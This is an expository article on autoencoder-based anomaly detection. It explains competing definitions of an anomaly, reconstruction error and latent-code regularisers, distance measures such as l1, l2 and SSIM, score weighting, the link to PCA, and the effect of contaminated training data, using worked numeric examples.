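# Reconstruction, density, cluster and centroid definitions of an anomaly in deep outlier detection

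## Anomalies, autoencoders and anomaly scores

Anomaly detection, or outlier detection, is the search for items that differ from most of a dataset, such as a thief's purchases on someone else's card or a cracked casting on a production line. Most authors treat "anomaly" and "outlier" as synonyms and use "normal" to mean ordinary data, whether or not it follows a bell curve. Many current detectors use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. These detectors score an input by how much the rebuilt copy differs from it. The score often includes a second term that depends on where the code lies, and this term implies a particular definition of an anomaly.

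### From suspicion to a criterion

There is no settled definition of an anomaly. In 1980 the statistician Douglas Hawkins described an outlier as an observation so far from the others that one suspects a different mechanism produced it. An investigator can work with this description, but a computer cannot, because it does not specify how far is far enough, how to measure distance, or which other observations to compare against. The mechanism is also unobserved, so the suspicion has to come from the observed values alone.

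Hyndman, Kandanaarachchi and Turner (2026), in *When lookout sees crackle*, cite Hawkins beside an equally open formula of 1978 by Vic Barnett and Toby Lewis (an observation that appears inconsistent with the rest of the data), and then add the missing parts themselves. They take a probability density p, a function that is high where data are plentiful and low where they are sparse, and a small number α. An observation y is anomalous if

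Pr( p(Y) ≤ p(y) ) < α,

where Y is a fresh draw from p. In words: fewer than a share α of new observations would land anywhere as sparse as the spot where y lies. With the standard bell curve and α = 0.05, the rule flags everything beyond about 1.96 on either side of zero. It also flags about one in twenty perfectly ordinary observations, since the curve puts that share of its own draws out there.

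Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, give a nearly identical definition, in which an anomaly is a point where the density of normal behaviour is at or below some threshold. They assume that normal data lie in a small, bounded region while anomalies may lie anywhere. They also note that the true density is unknown outside a few cases, such as known physical laws, so a detector has to estimate it. Both groups use density to complete Hawkins's description, but his wording equally allows other measures, such as the distance to a typical example or how badly a learned rule accounts for the observation.

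What counts as an anomaly also depends on the purpose of the search. *SNAD*, a 2026 paper on discovery in astronomical data, gives the example of a supernova specialist who might overlook an odd feature that an expert on Cepheids, a class of pulsating stars, would spot at once. Flares on small red stars are familiar to astronomers but can still count as anomalies in a data set where they are rare.

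### Anomalies, novelties and out-of-distribution inputs

Some authors distinguish anomalies, outliers and novelties, and Ruff and colleagues illustrate the difference with cats. If the normal data are pictures of cats, a dog is an anomaly in the narrow sense, because it comes from a different distribution. A LaPerm, a rare breed, is an outlier. A new breed is a novelty, and the model ought to adapt to it. They then drop the distinction because essentially the same methods find all three. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add that people look for anomalies as errors or fraud but welcome novelties as material to learn from.

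An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source than the training data. In a standard test, researchers train a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then show it photographs of house numbers. An anomaly is defined instead by how an input measures against a criterion, so an input can be one without being the other. For example, a flawless counterfeit banknote is out-of-distribution but passes every measurement, while a genuine note that has been through the wash comes from the right source but fails several.

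*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) criticizes detectors that rely on a classifier's internal features. These detectors test whether an input produces unusual features, and where that differs from whether the input came from outside the training distribution, the errors are irreducible. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives a small example in which a network trained on handwritten digits assigns very low uncertainty to some pictures of clothing and high uncertainty to some digits.

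### Four kinds of anomaly

Han, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *ADBench*, a comparison of 30 detection algorithms on 57 data sets, sort anomalies into four kinds.

A *global* anomaly is far from everything, like a supermarket receipt for forty thousand pounds.

A *local* anomaly is unusual only compared with its neighbours. Suppose every house in a terrace sold for between 300,000 and 305,000 pounds, except one that sold for 330,000. A gap of that size would not be unusual among the villas across town, whose prices differ by hundreds of thousands. *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data* (2023) describes a local anomaly as lying in a region that is sparse compared with the normal regions nearby, so a single density cut-off for the whole data set will not isolate it.

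*Clustered* anomalies resemble one another. For example, a fault in a labelling machine might give sixty bottles the same crooked label. Because each bottle has close neighbours in the data, a detector that flags isolated points may miss all of them, an effect known as masking.

A *dependency* anomaly combines ordinary values in an unusual way. A census contains many six-year-olds and widows, but a six-year-old widow is almost certainly a clerical error.

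To test detectors on one kind of anomaly at a time, Han and colleagues fit a statistical model to the normal data and distort the model. For local anomalies, they keep the centres of the groups and multiply the covariance, which governs the spread, by five. For clustered anomalies, they multiply the mean by five, which moves whole groups away. They draw global anomalies uniformly from a range slightly wider than that of the data. For dependency anomalies, they draw each feature independently to remove the links between features, so only the combination of values is abnormal, not the values in any single column.

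None of the 14 unsupervised algorithms (those that use no labels) was statistically better than the others, and their performance depended on the kind of anomaly. This fits the argument in *On the Nature and Types of Anomalies* (2020) that no single algorithm can identify every type. *Vendi Anomaly Scores for Efficient and Accurate Anomaly Detection* (2026) still uses the scheme, and in its results, local anomalies that lie in the region of another class were generally the hardest for the methods to detect.

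### How an autoencoder works

All four kinds of definition need a measure of distance, and the obvious measures can work poorly on raw data. Ruff and colleagues show an image of a white cat that is closer, pixel by pixel, to an image of a dog than to images of the other cats. An autoencoder learns a shorter description of the data, which can be used to measure distance instead.

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, for example, is a list x of 784 numbers. The first half of an autoencoder, the encoder f, turns this list through successive layers into a much shorter one, perhaps ten numbers long, called the latent code f(x). The layer that holds the code is the bottleneck. The second half, the decoder g, expands the ten numbers back into 784, giving the rebuilt image g(f(x)). The reconstruction error is the distance between x and g(f(x)), usually measured as the average of the squared differences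 between corresponding pixels.

Training repeatedly computes this error on the training images and adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce it. This requires no labels because the input is also the target output. Ten numbers cannot encode 784 unrelated values, so the error falls only to the extent that the network exploits regularities the training images share. The whole approach relies on the expectation that an input lacking those regularities will come back distorted, but training does not guarantee this.

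In a toy case, the inputs are pairs of numbers, the code is a single number, and all the training points lie on the diagonal between (0, 0) and (10, 10). *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) also uses this layout. One way to reconstruct the training points perfectly is for the encoder to average the pair and the decoder to output that average twice. The point (3, 3) has the code 3 and comes back as (3, 3), with an error of 0. The point (1, 5) also has the code 3 and comes back as (3, 3), but its squared differences are 4 and 4, so its mean squared error is 4. Both 1 and 5 are ordinary values, so this is a dependency anomaly. The reconstruction error reveals it even though the code looks entirely normal.

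By contrast, the autoencoder copies (100, 100) exactly, so the error is 0. Only the code shows that the point is an anomaly, since 100 lies far outside the training codes, which run from 0 to 10. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, a test suite for detectors that monitor learning agents, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) say the autoencoder's main limitation is that it can rebuild some out-of-distribution inputs too well. This is the reason for interest in a second term based on the code.

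### Clean and contaminated training data

In one common setting the training data contain only normal examples, and anomalies turn up later, at test time. In the other, the detector learns from a mixture without anyone knowing which examples are which. Ruff and colleagues write the mixture as

P = (1 − η) P⁺ + η P⁻,

where P⁺ is the distribution of normal data, P⁻ that of anomalies, and η the contamination rate. At η = 0.02, a training set of 10,000 examples holds about 200 anomalies, and training lowers the reconstruction error on those along with the rest. Clustered anomalies are likely to do the most harm here. Training minimises an average, so sixty near-identical crooked labels have sixty times the pull of one.

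The names for these settings are inconsistent. Bouman and Heskes call training on normal data "semi-supervised" and training on a mixture "unsupervised". Ruff and colleagues find the first usage confusing and reserve "semi-supervised" for cases where a few examples are labelled, possibly including anomalies. They also doubt that guaranteed clean data are common. Practitioners usually have unlabelled data that they can reasonably believe is mostly normal, but a machine that supplied "healthy" recordings, for example, may already have been wearing out. Han and colleagues treat this as a distinguishing feature of the field, since anomaly detection usually does not assume a clean training set, while neighbouring tasks such as novelty and out-of-distribution detection may.

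### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

A detector gives each input an anomaly score, where a higher score means more anomalous. The user picks a threshold, and the detector flags inputs that score above it. A flagged normal input is a false positive, or false alarm, and an unflagged anomaly is a false negative, or miss. Bouman and Heskes define a perfect detector as one that scores every anomaly higher than every normal input, so some threshold avoids both errors.

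Real scores overlap. Suppose five normal inputs score 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and two anomalies score 4 and 9.

| Threshold | Scores flagged | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 8, 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.5 | 4, 5, 8, 9 | 2 | 0 |

The right row depends on how much harm each type of error does. A hospital that screens for tumours will accept false alarms to avoid missing a tumour, while the operator of a monitoring system that raises thousands of alerts a day may accept some misses to get fewer false alarms.

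Researchers who want to compare detectors without choosing a threshold mostly report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of anomalies detected against the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold moves from high to low. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input. The example has 5 × 2 = 10 such pairs. The anomaly at 9 scores higher than all five normal inputs and the one at 4 scores higher than three, so the AUROC is 8/10 = 0.8. Random scores would give 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Some authors, including Yang and colleagues, score how normal an input looks and count normal inputs as the positive class. Reversing both conventions together leaves the AUROC unchanged.

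AUROC can make a detector look better than it is when anomalies are rare. If the example had 95 more normal inputs, all scoring below 4, the anomalies would score higher in 198 of 200 comparisons and the AUROC would rise to 0.99. Yet someone who checked the three highest scores would still find one anomaly and two false alarms.

The figure also doesn't show which anomalies a detector finds. Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, planted five kinds of anomaly in a company ledger of about 280,000 postings. An autoencoder's top 100 contained 98 anomalies on average, but at least 95.8 of them were of one kind, postings to an account that the company had never used before. The data format gave each account its own column, so an unused account showed up as a column that no learned regularity could explain. A detector based on the distance to the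 nearest neighbours found only a third as many anomalies, but they were of several kinds, so an auditor might well prefer it.

The two detectors disagree because they make different assumptions about what makes an input anomalous. Li, Chen and colleagues (2020) call such an assumption a definition hypothesis and work with four of them in *AutoOD*, a method that searches automatically for a good detector design. Under the reconstruction hypothesis, an anomaly is an input that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly. The other three hypotheses concern the input's latent code. Under the density hypothesis, an anomaly's code lies where the codes of normal data are sparse; under the cluster hypothesis, it belongs to none of the groups that normal codes form; and under the centroid hypothesis, it lies far from a centre around which normal codes gather.

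## How a reconstruction distance and a regulariser form one score

Whichever of the four hypotheses a detector uses, Li and colleagues write its anomaly score as a sum of two terms:

score = DIST(g(f(x)), x) + DEFINEREG(f(x)).

DIST is the reconstruction distance, which measures how far the rebuilt input g(f(x)) is from x. DEFINEREG is a regulariser, a term added to a training objective to steer what a network learns. Here it expresses the chosen hypothesis as a number computed from the code f(x). An input can score high because it is rebuilt poorly, because its code lies in a region that counts as anomalous under the hypothesis, or because both are true to a moderate degree.

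### The parts of a detector

AutoOD describes a detector as a triple (A, H, L). A is the architecture of the autoencoder, including the number of layers and the size of the filters. H is the definition hypothesis, and L is the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. H fixes the regulariser, so only the distance in L remains to be chosen. Four hypotheses and four distances give 16 pairs for every architecture. For a six-layer network, this makes about 3.9 × 10²³ designs in total, too many to compare by hand.

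The regularisers come from earlier detectors. AutoOD cites *Anomaly Detection with Robust Deep Autoencoders* (Zhou and Paffenroth, 2017) for the reconstruction hypothesis. The density term comes from *Deep Autoencoding Gaussian Mixture Model for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Zong et al., 2018), the cluster term from *Deep Clustering with Convolutional Autoencoders* (Guo, Liu et al., 2017), and the centroid term from *Deep One-Class Classification* (Ruff, Vandermeulen et al., 2018).

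| Hypothesis | What the regulariser measures |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | The mean squared error between the input and its rebuilt version |
| Density | The energy of the code: the negative logarithm of the density that a fitted mixture of bell curves gives it |
| Cluster | The mismatch between the code's degrees of membership in several groups and a sharpened version of them |
| Centroid | How far the code's squared distance from a centre exceeds the squared radius of a sphere |

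The reconstruction row fits the formula badly. DEFINEREG receives only the code, but nobody can compute a squared error without the input and the decoder as well. The row also differs from what Zhou and Paffenroth did. They split the training data X into a part C that the autoencoder can copy and a remainder S that holds noise and outliers, and then minimise

‖C − g(f(C))‖₂ + λ‖S‖₁,

where ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in S. The number λ is the price of moving data into S. At a low price much of the data ends up there, and the autoencoder copies the rest easily. At a high price the autoencoder has to cope with nearly everything. AutoOD's formula has no counterpart to λ.

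### Four distances

The l1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the pixels of x and those of g(f(x)). The squared l2 distance is the sum of the squared differences, and the l2 distance is the square root of that sum. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1. In one image, the autoencoder leaves out a black speck on a white background, so a single pixel is off by 1. In another, the reconstruction has a faint smudge, so 100 pixels are off by 0.05 each.

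| Distance | Speck: one pixel off by 1 | Smudge: 100 pixels off by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | 1 | 5 |
| Squared l2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| l2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The smudge ranks higher under l1 and the speck under l2, so the choice depends on which kind of flaw the user cares about.

The l2,1 distance takes the l2 length of the errors within each group and adds up the lengths. Errors of 3 and 4 in the same group give √(9 + 16) = 5, while the same errors in different groups give 3 + 4 = 7. A penalty of this form therefore favours solutions in which the errors are concentrated in a few groups. Zhou and Paffenroth arrange their data as a table with one row per image and one column per pixel. Grouping by column suits a camera with a bad pixel, which corrupts the same column in every image, while grouping by row suits a single anomalous image, such as a handwritten 7 among 2s.

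If each image forms one group, it contributes its l2 distance to the l2,1 total, so test images rank in the same order as under squared l2. Training changes, however. Under squared l2, one training image with an error of 10 adds as much to the loss as a hundred images with an error of 1, but under l2,1 it adds only as much as ten. This weakens the influence of outliers in a contaminated training set, but *Robust Subspace Recovery Layer for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) argues that an autoencoder with this loss may still not withstand adversarial outliers.

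These distances all ignore where pixels are. If someone shuffled the pixels of an image and of its rebuilt version in the same way, none of the results would change. The structural similarity index (SSIM) instead compares small windows of the two images. Bergmann, Löwe and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Unsupervised Defect Segmentation by Applying Structural Similarity To Autoencoders*, mostly use windows of 11 by 11 pixels. For windows p and q with mean brightnesses μₚ and μ_q, variances σₚ² and σ_q², and covariance σₚ_q,

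SSIM(p, q) = (2μₚμ_q + c₁)(2σₚ_q + c₂) / [(μₚ² + μ_q² + c₁)(σₚ² + σ_q² + c₂)].

The constants c₁ = 0.01 and c₂ = 0.03 keep the division stable. The means capture luminance, the variances capture contrast, and the covariance captures structure, meaning whether light and dark fall in the same places in both windows. SSIM is 1 for identical windows and never drops below −1.

Suppose half the pixels in a window of striped cloth have the value 0.4 and half have the value 0.6. The squared error is 0.04 at every pixel whether the rebuilt window is 0.2 brighter throughout or has its light and dark stripes swapped, but SSIM is about 0.95 in the first case and only 0.2 in the second.

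In photographs of woven fabric, both l2 and SSIM pick out metal pins lying on the cloth, whose grey values differ sharply from the background. A cut in the cloth changes the texture more than the brightness, and only SSIM segments it well. Bergmann and colleagues also found that l2 gives large errors wherever the autoencoder puts an edge slightly out of place, even on faultless cloth. On images of nanofibres, replacing l2 with SSIM raised the pixel-level AUROC from 0.688 to 0.966 with the same architecture. This replacement changed both the training loss and the test measure, so the figure does not separate their effects. But both autoencoders removed the defects from the rebuilt images, and only the SSIM comparison revealed them, which suggests that the test measure accounts for much of the gain.

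SSIM goes up as images become more alike, so a detector has to reverse it. *Segmentation of cell-level anomalies in electroluminescence images of photovoltaic modules* (2021) does this by minimising −SSIM. Another option is 1 − SSIM, which is 0 for a perfect copy.

### Training loss and test score

During training, the regulariser pushes the network to place normal codes near a centre, for example, or in tight groups. At test time the network's weights are fixed, and the regulariser only helps to rank inputs. A regulariser can do well in one of these roles and badly in the other.

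Training uses a single number for the whole data set, but scoring requires one for each input. Every regulariser in AutoOD's table except the density term is a sum or an average over inputs. Adding the same total to every score would not change the ranking, so a detector has to use each input's own contribution to that total.

Even that share may rank inputs poorly, because the centroid regulariser penalises only codes outside the sphere. With a squared radius of 4, codes at squared distances of 1 and 3 from the centre both get a penalty of 0, and a code at 5 gets 1. This is reasonable in training, where codes inside the sphere need no further pull, but it leaves the first two inputs tied when the penalty is used as a score. Ruff and colleagues (2018) avoid the tie by scoring with the squared distance itself.

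They also prove that if the layers of their network contain bias terms (constants added to a layer's output), the network can map every input to the centre. The sphere then shrinks to a point and the data part of the loss falls to zero, but every input gets the same score, so the score cannot distinguish anomalies from normal inputs. They call this hypersphere collapse. Including a reconstruction distance in the training loss works against this collapse, because a decoder cannot rebuild different images from the same code.

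A milder version of the problem appears in clustering. In *Improved Deep Embedded Clustering with Local Structure Preservation*, Guo, Gao and colleagues (2017) compared training on a clustering loss alone with training on the clustering loss plus a reconstruction loss. On handwritten digits, the combined version ended with a higher clustering loss but grouped 88.06% of the images correctly, against 86.55% for the clustering loss alone. Their explanation is that the clustering loss distorts the codes when used alone. Anyone choosing between the two networks by clustering loss would have picked the less accurate one, though the gap is small and the task was not anomaly detection.

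Many detectors deliberately use one measure for training and another for scoring. Bergmann and colleagues tested an autoencoder whose training loss also compared features that a pretrained network extracted from the input and its reconstruction, but they scored images by pixel differences alone. The extra term helped on the nanofibres but not on either of two fabrics. In *Anomaly detection using data depth* (2022), one autoencoder trained on squared error and another on l1, and both scored test inputs by squared error. The l1 version did little better, and in most cases both failed once anomalies exceeded 10% of the training data.

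A detector can perform well even when its anomaly score differs from its training loss. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching*, train a network to predict the vector that would carry an input to the origin. Training averages the prediction error over randomly chosen time steps, while the test score uses the error at one fixed step. Their detector ranked first by AUROC against 44 others on 47 data sets from ADBench.

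### The missing weight

AutoOD's formula adds its two terms without a weight, so the term with the larger scale dominates. An example is the toy autoencoder that averages a pair of numbers, with training codes from 0 to 10, a centre at 5, and a regulariser equal to the squared distance from the code to the centre.

| Input | Mean squared error | Regulariser | Sum | Sum with the error multiplied by ten |
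|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10), normal | 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| (1, 5), anomaly | 4 | 4 | 8 | 44 |
| (100, 100), anomaly | 0 | 9,025 | 9,025 | 9,025 |

In the plain sum, the normal point (10, 10) ranks above the anomaly (1, 5). Multiplying the error by ten reverses this order, as would any factor above 5.25. The point (100, 100) ranks highest with or without the factor of ten.

Implementation choices can introduce factors of this size unintentionally. Summing squared errors over 784 pixels instead of averaging them multiplies the distance by 784. Storing pixels as 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies l1 by 255 and squared l2 by 65,025. *Robust Autoencoders for Collective Corruption Removal* (2023) lists this sensitivity to scale as an obvious drawback of l1. By contrast, 1 − SSIM cannot exceed 2, so a regulariser with values in the hundreds will dominate it.

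The scale of the codes is arbitrary as well. Suppose the toy encoder outputs a tenth of the average and the decoder multiplies by ten to compensate. The reconstructions don't change, but the regulariser becomes a hundred times smaller. The anomaly (1, 5) then scores 4.04 and the normal point (10, 10) scores 0.25. If the regulariser is also part of the training loss, the network can lower that loss by shrinking its codes, without learning anything new about the data.

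The obvious remedy is to add an explicit weight. Guo and colleagues multiply their clustering loss by a weight γ, which they set to 0.1 after trying seven values from 0.01 to 1. They recommend keeping γ below 1 so that the clustering loss adjusts the codes only slightly. For scoring, *Improving Novelty Detection using the Reconstructions of Nearest Neighbours* (2021) uses a weight α between 0 and 1 to balance distances between codes against distances between images.

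Choosing the weight is still hard without known anomalies. In the toy case, a factor of ten looks right only if you already know that (1, 5) is an anomaly. AutoOD's search does use known anomalies, which make up 5% of the validation set that guides it. But AutoOD has no weight to adjust, so the search can change the balance between the distance and the regulariser only indirectly, by choosing a different distance, hypothesis or architecture.

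Another remedy is to measure the code in units of its own spread. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (Denouden, Salay and colleagues, 2018) addresses inputs like (100, 100), which the autoencoder rebuilds too well. It adds the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the normal codes vary in each direction, to the reconstruction error, and reports that this often improves detection. Shrinking all the codes by a factor of ten no longer changes the score, because their spread shrinks too. If the toy codes are evenly spread from 0 to 10, their variance is about 8.3. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then 3 for (10, 10) and 0.48 for (1, 5). Adding the reconstruction errors gives 3 and 4.48, which correctly ranks (1, 5) as more anomalous. The units of the input still matter. If the same data were recorded in units ten times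 larger, the error on (1, 5) would drop from 4 to 0.04, and the order would reverse again.

A single weight also treats errors of the same size as equally suspicious everywhere, but *ARES* (2022) found on real data sets that the typical error on normal inputs varies with the region of the latent space. For instance, a finely patterned shirt may be harder to reconstruct than a plain one but just as normal. ARES therefore compares each input's reconstruction error, and the density around its code, with those of its nearest neighbours.

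If some labelled anomalies are available, a small network can learn how to combine the terms, but a term with many dimensions can still dominate one with few. *Feature Encoding with AutoEncoders for Weakly-supervised Anomaly Detection* (2021) combines the reconstruction error, a single number, with two long vectors. The vectors would probably dominate the error in later layers, so the method feeds the error in again at every layer.

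### When one term is redundant

For some of the options in AutoOD, the weight doesn't affect how inputs are ranked. Under the reconstruction hypothesis with squared l2 distance, the regulariser repeats the reconstruction distance, so an input with a squared error of d gets a score of 2d, or d plus some fixed fraction of d if one term is a sum and the other an average. Inputs are then ranked as they would be by a plain autoencoder. The same holds for unsquared l2, since a distance plus its own square always rises with the distance.

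With l1 as the distance, the regulariser does add information, because l1 and squared l2 are sensitive to different errors. The smudge then scores 5 + 0.25 = 5.25 and the speck 1 + 1 = 2, so the smudge still scores higher, but by a smaller ratio than under l1 alone. AutoOD's menu presents the distances as alternatives, but the design it reports for photographs of industrial products lists both l2,1 and SSIM.

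The regulariser also contributes little to locating a defect within an image. The code describes the whole image, so the regulariser gives one number for all its pixels, and adding that number to each pixel's error cannot change the pixels' ranking. Bergmann and colleagues point out that scoring each pixel from the code would require running the network separately for each one.

Some of the original methods instead leave the reconstruction distance out of the sum. Ruff and colleagues (2018) score an input only by the squared distance from its code to the centre. In the toy example, this would catch (100, 100) but miss (1, 5), which scores 4 while the normal point (10, 10) scores 25. Zong and colleagues use only the energy, but they compute it from both the code and measures of reconstruction error, so a badly copied input can still get a high score. The fitted spread of the normal data sets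 the balance between code and error, so the score needs no hand-chosen weight.

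## The reconstruction hypothesis: anomalies are inputs the autoencoder copies badly

Under the reconstruction hypothesis, the score needs no separate term for the code. For an input x with n features, Bouman and Heskes write it as

s(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²,

where x̂ = g(f(x)) is the rebuilt input. The hypothesis is that anomalies get higher values of s than normal inputs do. Beggel, Pfeiffer and Bischl (2019), in *Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders*, describe two common thresholds: the largest error on the training set, or a high percentile of the training errors, such as the 90th. A percentile is less sensitive to a few odd training images, but the 90th flags roughly one normal input in ten.

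### The argument and its gaps

The case for the hypothesis has three premises:

- Training makes normal inputs cheap to copy.
- The bottleneck stops the network from copying everything.
- Anomalies depend on features that the code does not keep.

If all of them hold, anomalies have larger errors. Li and colleagues give the argument in one sentence, which says that the autoencoder extracts the common factors of variation from normal samples and reconstructs those samples easily, and which covers anomalies only with the words "and vice versa".

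Training enforces the premise that the autoencoder copies normal inputs well, but only for inputs in the training set. A user can check whether the premise also holds for new inputs. Suzuki (2026), in *Autoencoder-based framework for anomaly detection in stellar spectra*, trained ten autoencoders, each on the spectra of 2,000 stars, and found only slightly different errors on the 770 spectra left out each time. This is reassuring for common stars, but an average over 770 spectra gives little information about rare ones.

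The architecture guarantees the bottleneck premise, because a code of ten numbers can produce at most a ten-dimensional family of outputs. The autoencoder therefore changes almost every possible image, but almost all of these are random noise. The anomalies that matter in practice, such as a cracked casting, share most of their features with normal inputs, so the bottleneck may not stop the autoencoder from copying them well.

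Training does not ensure that an autoencoder copies anomalies badly. The loss has no term that rewards doing so, and clean training data contains no anomalies. *Noise & pattern* (2025) says that the objective does not depend on whether an input is normal, and that a tighter bottleneck does not change this objective. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) likewise warns that low error on normal data is not enough in general to identify anomalies. Autoencoders may therefore copy anomalies badly on one data set but not on another, and they do copy some anomalies well even after training on clean data.

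### The linear case

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a case where one can calculate exactly what the argument delivers. PCA finds the d perpendicular directions in which the data vary most and keeps only the coordinates along them. If m is the mean of the training data and the columns of V are those directions, each of length 1, then

f(x) = Vᵀ(x − m) and g(f(x)) = m + VVᵀ(x − m).

The rebuilt input is the point nearest to x in a d-dimensional subspace through m (a line if d is 1, a plane if d is 2). The squared error is therefore the squared distance from x to that subspace.

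Suppose two thermometers hang in the same cold store, and each reading is recorded as its difference from that thermometer's average. The training data are (5, 3), (3, 5), (−5, −3) and (−3, −5). Their variance is 32 along the diagonal, where the two readings are equal, and 2 perpendicular to it. With d = 1, PCA keeps only the diagonal, so reconstruction replaces both readings in a pair with their mean.

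| Reading | Rebuilt as | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 3), normal | (4, 4) | 2 |
| (4, −4), the thermometers disagree | (0, 0) | 32 |
| (40, 40), the cooling has failed | (40, 40) | 0 |

As with the toy autoencoder that averages pairs, reconstruction error detects the mismatch but not the extreme reading. The failed cooling even gets a lower score than any training point.

The simplest autoencoders behave the same way. Hervé Bourlard and Yves Kamp showed in 1988 that an autoencoder with one hidden layer of d units and a linear output cannot achieve a lower squared error on its training data than PCA with d dimensions. Whatever the encoder does, the decoder can only add up d fixed patterns in varying amounts, so all its outputs lie in one d-dimensional subspace, and PCA already finds the best one. An S-shaped function in the hidden layer doesn't let the network beat PCA, and the network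 can match PCA only by keeping its hidden values in the range where that function is nearly linear. The decoder needs nonlinear layers of its own to follow curved data.

Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, showed that the error surface of a linear autoencoder has a single minimum, the PCA projection, up to equivalent choices of weights. They assumed that the data vary by a different, non-zero amount along each principal direction. Every other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle, from which some change of weights still lowers the error, so gradient training has no poor local minimum to get stuck in. In the cold store, keeping the direction across the diagonal is such a saddle, with an average error of 32, compared with 2 at the minimum.

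They also showed that the network's error on a pattern it has never seen is exactly that pattern's distance to the subspace. They were studying how well such networks generalise, but this distance also serves as an anomaly score.

Only the combined map from input to output is unique. If a decoder matrix A and an encoder matrix B reach the minimum, so do AC and C⁻¹B for any invertible matrix C. So both the scale and the skew of the codes are arbitrary.

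### What a large error picks up

The disagreeing thermometers show a broken correlation. The error also rises when an input has parts that the training data lack, as with Suzuki's stars. Each spectrum gives a star's brightness at 4,563 wavelengths, and the autoencoder compresses it to ten numbers. Out of 6,522 spectra, those of four stars were repeatedly among the five with the largest errors in the models.

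Two were carbon stars, whose molecules absorb light in bands that most stars lack. Another was a very red giant in a brief, late stage of its life. It lies at the end of a continuous range of colours where the data set has fewer than ten objects, so the network had to extrapolate even though the spectrum has no unfamiliar features. The last was a common type of star with a spurious excess of light near 9,500 ångströms, most likely an artefact of the instrument or the data processing.

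The ranking varied between training runs. The ten models had the same architecture and settings, and differed only in the random selection of training spectra and the usual randomness of training. One carbon star was in the top five of all ten models, but the star with the artefact came first in three and missed the top five in the other seven. Suzuki therefore looks for objects with large errors across several models, which is sensible but favours anomalies that every run reconstructs badly.

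Noise also raises the error, because a short code can't capture random variation. Suzuki's rebuilt spectra therefore look smoother than the originals, and the difference between them contains the noise. In a linear autoencoder with 784 pixels and a ten-number code, independent noise of standard deviation σ adds about 774σ² to the squared error. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and σ rises from 0.05 to 0.07, the error grows by about 1.9, whereas a single pixel that flips from white to black adds at most 1. A flawless part photographed by a slightly noisier camera can therefore get a higher anomaly score than a part with a small black speck.

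### Why the error can locate a defect

The reconstruction error averages one term per pixel, so a user can also plot the terms as a map. If the decoder replaces a scratch with the clean surface it learned in training, the map is bright at the scratch and dark elsewhere. Li and colleagues use such maps for one of their two test tasks, marking defective regions pixel by pixel.

The map is reliable only if the intact part of the input largely determines the code. When the two thermometers read (4, −4), both rebuilt values are 0 and both squared errors are 16, so the map cannot show which instrument is broken. If the same linear scheme has ten thermometers, nine reading 4 and one reading −4, every rebuilt value is the mean, 3.2. The squared error is then 0.64 for each good thermometer and 51.84 for the broken one. A small defect in a large image resembles one broken thermometer among ten, but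 a defect that covers half the image is closer to one broken thermometer out of two.

A reconstruction error may be in the right place and still misrepresent the anomaly. For the star with the artefact, the input was already too bright near 9,500 ångströms, and several of Suzuki's models reconstructed that region as even brighter. The residual marked the right wavelengths, but by itself it would have suggested that light was missing there.

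### When the training data contain anomalies

Contamination undermines the argument's first step, because training minimizes reconstruction error over the whole training set, including any anomalies in it. If two faulty readings, (6, −6) and (−6, 6), are added to the four normal ones from the cold store, the total squared spread across the diagonal becomes 152, against 128 along it, so PCA now keeps the direction in which the thermometers disagree. Each faulty reading then has an error of 0 and each normal one an error of 32. Two faulty readings in six is a high proportion, but because errors are squared, a much smaller proportion can have the same effect if the readings are extreme enough. Among 1,000 normal readings with the same spread, two faulty ones at (87, −87) and (−87, 87) would be enough.

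A linear autoencoder with a one-number code can learn only one of the two patterns, but a flexible network can learn both. Beggel and colleagues trained a flexible network on handwritten digits, with 95% zeros as normal data and 5% twos as anomalies. At first the error on the zeros fell much faster. After a few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the error on the twos began to fall faster, and after 10,000 epochs the network copied both about equally well.

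Their explanation is that, under a squared-error loss, each example pulls on the weights in proportion to its error. Suppose 95 zeros are each off by 0.1 and five twos are each off by 2. The zeros together pull with a strength of 9.5 and the twos with a strength of 10, so the twos influence each update more.

Stopping training early is only a partial remedy. After 100 or 1,000 epochs, the network copied zeros better than twos, but it did not yet copy zeros accurately, and training took more than 4,000 epochs to converge. A smaller network has the same trade-off because it also copies normal images less well.

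Contamination may not account for all of the poor detection in these experiments. When twos made up only 0.1% of the training data, about six images, the plain autoencoder had a balanced accuracy of 0.68 both on twos and on digits absent from training. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of anomalies caught and the share of normal inputs passed.) If the main problem were that the network had learned to copy twos, it should have caught the other digits more easily. Long training also led to false alarms on more and more normal test images, although the threshold was set so that only a tenth of the training images could exceed it. This suggests the network had partly memorised its training images, which would hurt detection even with clean data.

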